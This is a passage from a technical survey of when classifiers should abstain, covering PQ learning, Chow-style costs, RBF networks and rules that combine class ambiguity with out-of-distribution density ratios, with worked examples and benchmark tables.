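Even under these assumptions, nobody can guarantee a low error rate for a classifier that must always answer. The training examples may leave the label of every test input undetermined. Or an adversary may find one input that the classifier gets wrong and submit only that input, repeatedly, which gives even a classifier with almost no errors on $P$ an error rate of 100 percent. An abstention rule fixed in advance doesn't solve this, because the adversary can repeat any error that gets past the rule. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the learner the unlabeled test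 inputs before it decides where to abstain. This suits a filter for offensive images that runs once a day over everything users have posted.

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct label is positive inside some unknown interval and negative outside it. If the training set contains positive examples with negative examples on both sides, the label is uncertain only in the two gaps between the outermost positive examples and the nearest negative ones. A classifier that abstains in those gaps and uses the known label everywhere else makes no errors.

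If all the training examples are negative, the interval could be in any gap between neighbouring examples. The learner rejects only the gaps that contain more than $k$ test inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else, because rejecting every gap would mean rejecting practically all future inputs, including those from $P$. The true interval fits inside one gap, so the learner makes at most $k$ errors.

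Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of functions. It first trains an ordinary classifier $h$. Then it looks for another function in the class that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and rejects every input where the two disagree. It repeats this until it can't find another such function.

With $n$ training and $n$ test inputs, the share of $Q$ that gets a wrong answer plus the share of $P$ that the learner rejects is at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way (2 for intervals). Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of guarantee PQ learning and prove that no learner can improve on the square root. Ordinary learning, where $P = Q$, achieves about $d/n$. For $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$,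 the two rates are 0.01 and 0.0001, so allowing arbitrary test inputs makes the rate 100 times larger.

The guarantee limits rejections on $P$ because no absolute limit on $Q$ is possible. If every test input is unfamiliar, the learner may have to reject them all. But the rejection rate on $Q$ is at most the rate on $P$ plus the total variation distance $|P - Q|_{TV}$, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

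Rejectron doesn't measure distance from the training data, so it can reject a dense cluster of test inputs close to training examples if the training data don't settle the label there. In the interval example with positive training examples, it rejects exactly the gaps where the boundary could be. An input can be far from the learned boundary but on the boundary of another function that fits the training data equally well. Abstaining for lack of data is then a kind of abstaining near the boundary that considers every plausible boundary.

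### A price for abstaining

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) uses Chow's losses, which are 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed $\alpha$ for an abstention. It averages the loss over the test inputs instead of the training distribution, so the treatment of unfamiliar inputs now affects the average.

Any function in the class that fits all the training labels might be the true one. For each possible choice of abstentions, Kalai and Kanade consider the function that would make the loss on the test inputs largest. They then choose the abstentions for which this worst loss is smallest. The learner can calculate the worst loss from the labelled training examples and the unlabelled test inputs, without knowing the true function or either distribution. The expected loss is at most

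$$\alpha\,|P-Q|_{TV} + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}$$

The first term is the extra loss from unfamiliar inputs. The second is the standard bound, when $P = Q$, for a classifier that always answers. Suppose the training data miss a region that contains 10 percent of the test inputs and otherwise match the test distribution. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the first term is $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. With $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the second is 0.0036.

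Someone who knew the missing region could abstain on all of it, adding 0.02 to their loss, and treat the rest as ordinary data. Kalai and Kanade's method chooses abstentions to minimize the worst-case loss, so its worst-case loss can't be higher than that person's. It can be lower, because abstaining in the missing region is unnecessary if all the functions that fit the training data agree there.

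They also prove a tighter bound that depends on the density ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$. For any $k \ge 1$, it replaces the total variation distance with the total amount by which $Q$ exceeds $kP$, and multiplies the second term by $k$. If no input is more than three times as common in testing as in training, choosing $k = 3$ removes the first term and raises the second from 0.0036 to 0.011. By this bound, an input that is rare in training is a problem only if it is much more common in testing.

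Kalai and Kanade point out that abstaining whenever the training data don't determine the label can mean rejecting every test input, even when $P = Q$. In the interval example with only negative training examples, a tiny positive interval could surround any new number, so the data don't determine its label. The strongest version of the case for abstaining far from the data is that nothing there supports any label. This also applies close to the data unless something limits which functions are plausible.

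Both papers assume that every input has a correct label, which excludes pure noise, for which every class is wrong. They still cover a lung scan with signs of a disease that did not exist when the training data were collected, as long as "abnormal" is the right label. The bounds are also of little use for large neural networks, whose VC dimension usually exceeds the number of training examples. Kalai and Kanade also warn that abstentions may fall unfairly on particular groups of people, and that the option to abstain is no excuse for failing to collect representative data.

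### Later work on PQ learning

Later theoretical work has mostly studied how much computation PQ learning takes. Rejectron must repeatedly find the function in a class that makes the fewest errors on a set of labelled examples, which is intractable in general even for many simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaced this step with a learner that only has to handle one-sided label noise, and proved that PQ learning is equivalent to learning with that kind of noise.

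That problem is hard even for linear classifiers. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by assuming that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. The algorithm looks for a polynomial whose square has a much larger average on the test inputs than on the training distribution, rejects the inputs where the square is very large, and repeats. In one dimension, a few sensor readings of 50 would greatly increase the average of $x^2$, so the algorithm would reject them. The rejected inputs are far from the training data in roughly the everyday sense.

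If some linear classifier fits all the labels, the running time for $p$ input dimensions is about $p$ raised to a multiple of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Without that assumption, the exponent grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is 10,000 for an error of 10 percent. The algorithm is a theoretical advance over earlier ones, whose running time was exponential in a power of the dimension, but it is still too slow to run on images.

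Goel and colleagues also studied a coarser kind of abstention, in which the learner may reject the whole test set if it detects a shift. Their algorithms tolerate a moderate shift, whereas earlier ones could reject everything after a tiny one. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) considers learners that may request the labels of inputs they choose. It reduces PQ learning for linear classifiers with a margin to the case where the boundary passes through the origin. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's actions and can hand control back to the expert in unfamiliar surroundings.

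### A network that loses confidence with distance

The methods so far add a rejector to a classifier. A radial basis function (RBF) network instead becomes unsure by itself as an input moves away from the training data. Its logit for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

where the $x_l$ are the training inputs, the $w_{kl}$ are learned weights, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly the influence of a training input fades. Far from all of them, every exponential is close to zero. All the logits are then almost equal, and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$.

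Hein and colleagues, who proved that networks with ReLU units behave in the opposite way, also worked out how far is far enough for an RBF network. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let $A$ be the largest of these sums. If $r$ is the distance to the nearest training input, every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

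The condition follows because no exponential exceeds $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so no two logits can differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. If that difference is at most $\ln(1+K\varepsilon)$, no class has a softmax probability above $1/K + \varepsilon$.

In a small example, class A has one training input at −2 and class B has one at 2. Each input has a weight of 5 for its own class and 0 for the other, and $\gamma = 1$. Then $A = 10$, and the required distance for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about 2.5. The next table compares this network with the perfect classifier for the two bell curves.

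| Input | Margin, both classifiers | Confidence, perfect classifier | Confidence, RBF network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x = 2$ | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.993 |
| $x = 5$ | 5 | almost 1 | 0.5002 |

A confidence threshold on the RBF network would reject the jammed sensor's reading at $x = 5$, although that reading is the farthest of the three inputs from the boundary. Low confidence therefore doesn't always mean that a boundary is near. The network gives almost the same output for $x = 0$ and $x = 5$, so a user who sees only the probabilities can't tell whether the input was ambiguous or unfamiliar.

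Unlike the learning theorems, this result doesn't require the unfamiliar input to have a correct label, so it covers noise that is far enough from the training inputs. It doesn't carry over to ordinary deep networks, and Hein and colleagues describe finding a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. The required distance also depends on the scale set by $\gamma$. In the example, reducing $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.01 increases that distance from 2.5 to 25.

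### Which distance?

The main objection to abstaining far from the data is that "far" has no meaning until someone chooses a space and a way to measure distance in it. Straight-line distance between pixel values, the obvious choice for images, works badly. Suppose the pixel values of CIFAR-10 photographs vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two unrelated photographs are then typically about 19.6 apart. An image of uniform noise is about 21.2 from either, only slightly farther. A blank gray image is only 13.9 away, which makes it closer to a photograph of a horse than most other photographs of horses are.

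Measuring distance between features avoids this problem, but the result depends on how the network was trained. On the same ordinary images, with $\tau$ and $\sigma$ both at 2, Balcan and colleagues' rule abstained 3.3 percent of the time with supervised features and 49.9 percent with self-supervised ones. An unfamiliar input can also have features close to those of a familiar class, in which case the rule gives an answer.

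Goldwasser and colleagues and Kalai and Kanade rely on a class of functions instead of a measure of distance. Suppose all the training examples below 0 belong to class A, and all those between 0 and 4 belong to class B. If the class of functions contains only those with a single boundary, every function that fits the data puts $x = 5$ in B, so there is no reason to abstain. If it also contains intervals, B might end at 4.5, so the label at $x = 5$ is uncertain. Whether the same training data support a label there depends on an assumption about how labels can vary, and a metric with a threshold is one such assumption.

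A second objection is that a classifier would label many unfamiliar inputs correctly. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) tests abstention under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the set of classes stays the same, so a shifted image still has a correct label among the known classes. For example, a new camera might add a faint pattern to every picture without changing what anyone sees in it. If that pattern never occurred in training, the training and test distributions don't overlap, and the total variation distance between them is 1. Goldwasser and colleagues' bound then allows the learner to reject every picture, even if the old classifier would have labeled nearly all of them correctly.

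In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) test which score best predicts errors on a mix of ordinary inputs and both kinds of unfamiliar input. Two margin-based scores did better than the existing scores across a variety of tasks. The margin therefore seems to remain informative under at least some kinds of shift, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not all that matters away from the training data.

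A defender of abstaining far from the training data can answer that a classifier may be right most of the time and still make too many errors. In the sleep-stage example, the classifier trained on adults was wrong about children 33.2 percent of the time, so rejecting all the children's recordings is better than classifying them if an abstention is less than about a third as bad as an error. But finding that error rate required labeling recordings of children, because it can't be calculated from the distance between their recordings and the adults'.

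## The case for weighing both reasons in one rule

Ambiguity and unfamiliarity can be different reasons to abstain and still belong in one decision. A deployed classifier receives hard inputs from the training distribution mixed with inputs from elsewhere, and it can only answer or abstain on each one. On this view, the open question is how much weight to give each kind of doubt. This task is usually called selective classification with out-of-distribution detection (SCOD), and Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) derived the best rule for it in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

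### The optimal rule

The rule penalizes three outcomes. The penalty is $c_{in}$ for abstaining on an ordinary (in-distribution) input, $c_{out}$ for answering an outside (OOD) input, and $1 - c_{in} - c_{out}$ for answering an ordinary input wrongly. The three penalties are set to add up to one, since only their proportions matter. Right answers on ordinary inputs and abstentions on outside inputs carry no penalty.

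As in Chow's proof, the best rule takes the cheaper option at every input. Let $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ be the densities of ordinary and outside inputs. Abstaining at $x$ contributes $c_{in}\,p_{in}(x)$ to the loss. Answering with the most probable class contributes

$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})\,p_{in}(x)\,\bigl(1 - \max_y p_{in}(y \mid x)\bigr) + c_{out}\,p_{out}(x)$$

Dividing both by $p_{in}(x)$ gives the rule, which is to abstain when

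$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})\bigl(1 - \max_y p_{in}(y \mid x)\bigr) + c_{out}\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} > c_{in}$$

The left side is a weighted sum of Chow's probability of error and the density ratio. Where outside inputs occur but ordinary inputs never do, only answering adds to the loss, so the classifier should abstain. Chow's loss doesn't determine what to do in that case, because it doesn't count outside inputs.

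If $c_{out} = 0$, answering an outside input does no harm, so the density ratio drops out and the rule reduces to Chow's rule, with a threshold of $c_{in}/(1 - c_{in})$ on the probability of error. If $c_{in} + c_{out} = 1$, mislabelling an ordinary input does no harm, so the classifier should abstain when the density ratio exceeds $c_{in}/(1 - c_{in})$, which is pure density-based rejection. Each of these simpler rules is therefore optimal when one of the two kinds of mistake does no harm.

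In the one-dimensional example, with classes centred on −2 and 2, suppose a faulty sensor produces readings spread evenly between −50 and 50, so their density is 0.01 throughout that range. With $c_{in} = c_{out} = 0.2$, the loss for a wrong answer on an ordinary input is 0.6, three times the loss for abstaining.

| Input | Probability of error | Density ratio | Left side | Decision (threshold 0.2) |
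|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.337 | abstain |
| $x = 2$ | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.010 | answer |
| $x = 5$ | almost 0 | 4.5 | 0.90 | abstain |

With $c_{out} = 0$ the classifier would answer at $x = 5$, and with $c_{in} = 0.2$ and $c_{out} = 0.8$ it would answer at $x = 0$. The next table shows the results of the three versions along the whole line.

| Rule | Abstains | Ordinary inputs rejected | Ordinary inputs mislabelled | Outside inputs answered |
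|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule ($c_{out} = 0$) | within 0.27 of the boundary | 3.1% | 1.1% | 99.5% |
| Density ratio only ($c_{out} = 0.8$) | beyond 3.79 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Combined ($c_{out} = 0.2$) | within 0.24 and beyond 4.45 | 3.4% | 1.3% | 8.4% |

Chow's rule, the density ratio and the combined rule all reject about the same share of ordinary inputs. Chow's rule halves the errors but accepts nearly every faulty reading. The density ratio rejects most faulty readings but prevents almost no errors. The combined rule does nearly as well as the better of the two on each measure.

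The combined rule can abstain on an input that two separate filters would both accept, because it adds moderate doubts together. Take an input whose top class has a probability of 0.8 and whose density ratio is 0.5. Its ambiguity contributes 0.12 and its unfamiliarity 0.10. Neither exceeds the threshold of 0.2, but their sum of 0.22 does, so the classifier abstains.

People who can't assign a penalty to abstaining may still know how many inputs they can pass on to a human. Narasimhan and colleagues let the user set a limit on the share of all inputs rejected, and a penalty $c_{fn}$ for answering an outside input, with $1 - c_{fn}$ as the penalty for a wrong answer. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are ordinary when the classifier is in use, the other weights become $c_{in} = \lambda\pi$ and $c_{out} = c_{fn} - \lambda(1-\pi)$. Here $\lambda$ is the penalty on rejections, and it lowers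 $c_{out}$ because rejecting an outside input also counts toward the limit. The designer only has to search for the $\lambda$ that keeps the classifier within the limit, without retraining anything.

### The same rule from other goals

A rule derived from one particular loss might not suit people with other goals. Franc and Prusa had already helped to show that Chow's ranking of inputs is also optimal for goals other than his. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, did the same for mixtures with outside inputs. They considered three goals:

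- minimising the average cost, with a price for each kind of mistake
- minimising the error rate among the ordinary inputs answered, while answering at least a set share of ordinary inputs and at most a set share of outside ones
- minimising the same error rate, while answering at least a set share of ordinary inputs and making sure that a set share of all the inputs answered are ordinary

All three lead to the same kind of rule. The classifier should give its most probable class if

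$$r(x) + \mu\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}$$

is below a threshold $\lambda$, and abstain if it is above. Here $r(x)$ is the expected loss of answering, which is the probability of error if every error counts as 1. Dividing Narasimhan and colleagues' rule by $1 - c_{in} - c_{out}$ gives this form too, with $\mu = \lambda = 1/3$ in the one-dimensional example.

The choice of goal therefore affects only two numbers, $\mu$ and $\lambda$. This strongly supports using both scores, because someone who rejects the particular penalties can change those numbers and keep the rest of the rule. However, the result assumes that the designer wants to avoid answering out-of-distribution inputs; otherwise, $\mu$ is zero.

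### Confidence and unseen classes

Narasimhan and colleagues show that using a classifier's confidence for both kinds of abstention can fail badly, even when an unseen class is closely related to the known ones and might be expected to confuse the classifier.

Suppose that a classifier learned only from cats and dogs, and that it now also meets foxes. Its probabilities leave foxes out, so they share out among cats and dogs whatever probability remains:

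$$p_{in}(\text{cat} \mid x) = \frac{p(\text{cat} \mid x)}{1 - p(\text{fox} \mid x)}$$

The more an image looks like a fox, the smaller the denominator and the more this inflates the probabilities of the known classes. The best rule, when only the detection of foxes matters, is to abstain if $p(\text{fox} \mid x)$ exceeds some threshold $t$. Rewritten in terms of confidence, it is to abstain when

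$$\max_{y} p_{in}(y \mid x) \ge \frac{\max_{y} p(y \mid x)}{1 - t}$$

where $y$ ranges over the known classes. The classifier should abstain when its confidence is above the threshold, whereas the usual rule abstains when confidence is too low. In the next table $t$ is 0.5, which is right if foxes make up half of all inputs and $c_{in} = c_{out}$.

| True probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Confidence | Abstain at or above | Decision |
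|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18, 0.02, 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.36 | abstain |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | answer |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | answer |

With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the classifier would answer on the probable fox and abstain on the ambiguous cat, when it should do the opposite. Reversing the direction of the threshold wouldn't help, because the classifier should answer on the last image, which has the same confidence as the probable fox. The right threshold differs from image to image and depends on how probable the unseen class is, which the classifier never learned. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any fixed confidence threshold, there are class probabilities that make its decisions differ from the optimal ones. They don't claim that this happens with every unseen class. If foxes usually got similar probabilities for cat and dog, low confidence would help identify them.

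### Adding the scores or multiplying them

Xia and Bouganis had already combined two scores in 2022, in a method called Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). It multiplies the doubt about the class by a factor that grows as the input looks less familiar. With confidence as the score for ambiguity and $s(x)$ as a score for familiarity, SIRC abstains when

$$\bigl(1 - \max_y p_y(x)\bigr)\bigl(1 + e^{-b(s(x) - a)}\bigr)$$

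is too large. For familiar inputs the factor is close to 1 and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold. The designer sets $a$ and $b$ from the average and spread of $s$ on ordinary data, so the method needs no outside examples.

A rule that multiplies the two scores has trouble with inputs that are unfamiliar but unambiguous. At $x = 5$ in the one-dimensional example, the probability of error is about two in a billion. SIRC would rank that input as more doubtful than $x = 0$ only if its factor were at least 240 million times as large at $x = 5$ as at $x = 0$. With a sum, a high density ratio is enough by itself. SIRC therefore isn't optimal in general, although it may work well when its factor varies enough.

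### Experiments with two scores

Franc and colleagues began with an artificial example where the right scores are known. Outside inputs cluster at the centre of one of three overlapping classes, where a confidence threshold would accept them. The classifier had to answer at least 70 percent of ordinary inputs and at most 20 percent of outside ones. Using the probability of error alone, it couldn't meet both limits. Using the density ratio alone, it met them but mislabelled 15.7 percent of the ordinary inputs it answered. The best weighted sum of the two scores reduced this to 13.3 percent.

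Their tests on real images showed much smaller gains. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST as ordinary data and added confidence to the score of a detector called KNN, which measures how far an input's features are from those of nearby training examples. With CIFAR-100 as the outside data for CIFAR-10, and the model answering 80 percent of ordinary images, the error rate was 0.676 percent for confidence, 0.665 percent for KNN and 0.652 percent for the sum. The difference between KNN and the sum is about one image in 8,000. The AUROC was 0.896 for both KNN and the sum, compared with 0.871 for confidence.

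The test also made it easy for the sum to do well. The limit on the share of outside images answered was set at the worst method's share, so it didn't constrain any method. The evaluation also chose the best weights for each operating point, and since giving confidence hardly any weight reproduces KNN alone, the sum could hardly do worse than KNN. Even so, Franc and colleagues' statement that their sums did better in all metrics isn't quite right. With MNIST as ordinary data and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) as outside data, ReAct, a detector that limits unusually strong activations in the network, had an AUROC of 0.985, while the better of the two sums had 0.976.

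Narasimhan and colleagues tested the rule on harder datasets. In one version, they used only ordinary data and replaced the density ratio with a residual score, which measures how much of an input's features lies outside the directions in which training features vary. They compared this version with a confidence score and with SIRC, which used the same residual score. Half the test images were out-of-distribution. The table gives the average loss among answered images over all abstention rates, with a weight of 0.75 on answering out-of-distribution images and 0.25 on mislabelling ordinary ones, so lower numbers are better.

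| Ordinary data | Outside data | Confidence | SIRC | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places (scenery) | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| ImageNet | CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Noise | 0.188 | 0.136 | 0.136 |

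On ImageNet, the combined rule had the lowest loss for five of eight outside datasets and did worse than confidence alone on the other three. Replacing the residual with the sum of the absolute feature values (the L1 norm) made the rule much less reliable. Its loss on noise images rose from 0.136 to 0.344, compared with 0.188 for confidence alone. SIRC with the same L1 score had a loss of 0.191, so the poor score did it little harm. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule often does worse than SIRC when both use the same inaccurate estimate of the density ratio.

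The combined rule is sensitive to the score's scale because it adds the density ratio to a probability. A score ten times too large can outweigh the classifier's uncertainty about the class, even though rescaling a score leaves its AUROC unchanged. Most detectors rank inputs but don't estimate the ratio.

In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) compared rough scores with a learned density ratio on ImageNet. To learn the ratio, they trained a small model to tell ordinary images from an unlabelled mixture, half of which came from the outside dataset. Their measure gives equal weight to the error rate among the ordinary images answered and the share of outside images answered, and averages the result over all shares of ordinary images answered. The table shows this measure in percent, and lower is again better. ASH is a recent detector that removes or simplifies some of the network's activations.

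| Rule | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| ASH | 19.04 | 13.76 | 6.95 | 7.03 | 8.85 |
| ASH and confidence, sum | 18.74 | 13.47 | 6.82 | 6.95 | 8.66 |
| Learned ratio | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| Learned ratio and confidence, SIRC | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Learned ratio and confidence, sum | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

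The best experimental evidence for weighing both reasons comes from adding confidence to a learned density ratio. Each is a poor rule by itself, but their sum has less than half the loss of the better one on SSB-Hard, iNaturalist and Textures. Adding confidence to ASH, however, lowers the loss by at most 0.3 points. The large gain requires a good estimate of the density ratio, and these estimates came from images in the same outside datasets that supplied the test images.

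Franc and colleagues also tuned SIRC and the sum on the test data to find their best possible settings, using a ratio learned from a clean outside sample. On SSB-Hard, this lowered SIRC's loss from 13.24 with standard settings to 6.59, and the sum's from 6.10 to 5.88. On NINCO, the tuned SIRC was slightly better than the tuned sum (6.61 against 6.67). The sum kept a clear lead only on Textures (4.23 against 7.45). Much of the sum's usual advantage therefore seems to come from having a formula for the right weights, and less of it from adding instead of multiplying.

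### The unknown outside distribution

The rule needs $p_{out}$, which is usually unknown. The next table keeps the costs at 0.2 and changes only the assumption about outside inputs. The input is always $x = 5$, where ordinary inputs have a density of 0.0022.

| Assumed outside inputs | Outside density at $x = 5$ | Density ratio | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even between −50 and 50 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.90 | abstain |
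| Even between −500 and 500 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.09 | answer |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 0.033 | 15 | 3.0 | abstain |
| Normal, mean −20, standard deviation 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | answer |

The input and the classifier are the same in every row. If faulty readings can take almost any value, hardly any of them will be close to 5, so a reading of 5 is more likely to be an unusual member of class B.

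The rule also depends on how common outside inputs are. Narasimhan and colleagues' $c_{out}$ has to include this frequency, while the cost-based version by Franc, Prusa and Paplham makes it a separate factor, multiplying the density ratio by the odds that an input comes from outside. The costs in the one-dimensional example fit a sensor that is faulty half the time, if answering on a faulty reading is as bad as abstaining unnecessarily. If only one reading in a hundred is faulty, the weight on the density ratio falls by a factor of 99 and the classifier should answer at $x = 5$, where about 96 percent of readings would then be genuine.

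Image tests show the same effect. When Narasimhan and colleagues reduced the share of outside images from 50 percent to 1 percent, the loss on CIFAR-100 with SVHN as outside data was 0.063 for confidence alone and 0.062 for the combined rule. A designer who expects very few outside inputs may gain little from the second score unless answering one of them would be very harmful. Goals that set separate limits for ordinary and outside inputs don't require knowing the share, but they still depend on what the outside inputs are like.

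The decision at $x = 5$ makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because that input is close to the edge of the region where the classifier answers. Spreading the faulty readings over a range ten times as wide moves the edge only from 4.45 to 5.25, and making them 99 times rarer moves it to 5.90. The density of ordinary inputs falls so fast that the classifier will abstain a little further out under any widely spread outside distribution. Being wrong about where outside inputs concentrate is more serious. If faulty readings cluster tightly around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the density ratio there is about 10, and the classifier should abstain on its most typical inputs.

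Which of these cases applies cannot be determined from ordinary data, however much there is. Franc and colleagues prove in *SCOD* that no algorithm that learns from ordinary data alone can get close to the best rule for every outside distribution, unless it has only one way of selecting inputs to choose from. In the one-dimensional example, the training data would be identical whether faulty readings spread evenly or cluster around 2, but the best decision at $x = 2$ is to answer if they spread evenly and abstain if they cluster.

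Abstaining on low density alone has the same difficulty. It ranks inputs by $1/p_{in}(x)$, which gives the same order as the density ratio when outside inputs are spread evenly over the input space. It therefore also makes an assumption about outside inputs, and that assumption depends on the choice of space, just as distance does.

One way to replace the assumption with evidence is to record what the classifier receives in use. The recording is an unlabelled mixture, in which some share $\pi_{mix}$ of the inputs are ordinary. A model trained to tell ordinary training inputs from recorded ones can estimate $p_{mix}(x)/p_{in}(x)$, and then

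$$\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} = \frac{1}{1-\pi_{mix}}\left(\frac{p_{mix}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} - \pi_{mix}\right)$$

If half the recorded inputs are ordinary, and inputs like $x$ are twice as common in the recording as in the training data, the density ratio is $(2 - 0.5)/0.5 = 3$. To find $\pi_{mix}$, Narasimhan and colleagues use inputs that are certainly ordinary. The outside density is zero for these inputs, so $p_{mix}/p_{in}$ equals $\pi_{mix}$. In their experiments, they used a random sample of ordinary images.

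This works well if future outside inputs resemble the recorded ones. When 90 percent of the recorded inputs were ordinary and the rest were outside images from the same source as those in the test, the loss on CIFAR-100 was 0.221 with outside images from SVHN and 0.199 with images from Places, compared with 0.307 and 0.338 for confidence alone.

A designer without such recordings can train on a general collection of images instead, but the rule may then handle other kinds of outside input poorly. When Narasimhan and colleagues used 300,000 random images, the loss was 0.289 for SVHN and 0.305 for Places. With images from the OpenImages collection, the loss for Places fell to 0.182, but the loss for SVHN rose to 0.315, slightly worse than with confidence alone. The residual score, which uses no outside images, had a loss of 0.205 on SVHN, lower than with either collection.

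Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, instead get a probability for the outside class from ordinary data alone. They train one yes-or-no classifier per known class, with the other known classes as negative examples. Combining the logits $g_1, \dots, g_K$ of these classifiers gives

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{g_j(x)}}$$

and leaves $1/(1 + \sum_j e^{g_j(x)})$ for the outside class. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give it a probability of 0.006. With logits of −95, −98 and −99, which softmax can't distinguish from 5, 2 and 1, its probability is almost 1. The 1 in the denominator acts as a fixed logit of zero for everything outside, which takes the place of an assumed outside density. The method therefore depends on the logits being low for unfamiliar inputs, although training never included any. To encourage this, Cheng and colleagues use networks that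 compare an input with a learned typical point (a prototype) for each class.

The combined rule also treats every answer to an outside input as a mistake, although a classifier can label some unfamiliar inputs correctly. In one of Narasimhan and colleagues' tests, the outside data were CIFAR-100 images with 15 kinds of corruption added. A version of the rule trained on random images had a loss of 0.185, compared with 0.359 for confidence, but this loss penalises the classifier even for labelling a corrupted image correctly. A fair penalty for answering would reflect how often such answers are wrong. For the sleep-stage classifier's answers about children, it would be about 0.2, a third of the 0.6 penalty for a wrong answer.

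## The objection that a classifier cannot recognise unfamiliar inputs

The combined rule needs a density ratio, and designers without examples of out-of-distribution inputs usually substitute a score from the classifier itself. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this substitution can't work reliably, however good the score.

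The objection is that a detector should estimate whether an input came from a different distribution, and that the usual scores measure other things. Confidence and other scores computed from logits measure how sure the classifier is about which known label fits. Scores computed from features measure how unusual the network's internal representation of the input is.

Suppose a network trained only to tell cats from dogs is shown an aeroplane. Its training encouraged only features that help separate cats from dogs. If it recognises cats by pointed shapes, for example, the aeroplane's nose and wings may produce the same features as a cat's ears. The network would then be confident that it sees a cat, and the features it computed would look ordinary too. More pictures of cats and dogs wouldn't help, because learning a feature that distinguishes aeroplanes wouldn't reduce the training error.

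### Mahalanobis distance

Li and colleagues' main example of a feature score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much features normally vary. If $f(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ the average features of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix (how much the features vary within a class, separately and together), the score is

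$$D(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

and the detector rejects inputs for which it is large. Take two unrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 away from the class average in the first feature scores 25, while one 5 away in the second scores only 0.25, because a deviation of that size is ordinary there.

Features that don't distinguish outside inputs can obscure the ones that do. Suppose there is one class, and outside inputs differ from it by 5 standard deviations in a single feature. A detector that uses only that feature has an AUROC of almost 1. Now suppose the detector also uses 999 features in which outside inputs look ordinary, and scores each input by summing its squared deviations, in units of standard deviations. Ordinary inputs then score about 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 45, and outside inputs average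 only about 25 more. The AUROC falls to about 0.65.

### Tests with an oracle

To see how much of this happens in practice, Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet against three outside datasets: ImageNet-OOD (objects from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000), iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures. For each pairing of model and dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both ordinary and outside images, then tested it on further images of both kinds. No real detector has this advantage, yet the oracle still couldn't fully separate the harder outside images from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from an AUROC of 1 irreducible, which is a little too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences in the same features that a linear one misses.

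They then tested how much irrelevant features hurt the Mahalanobis distance. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on the features of ordinary and outside inputs together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

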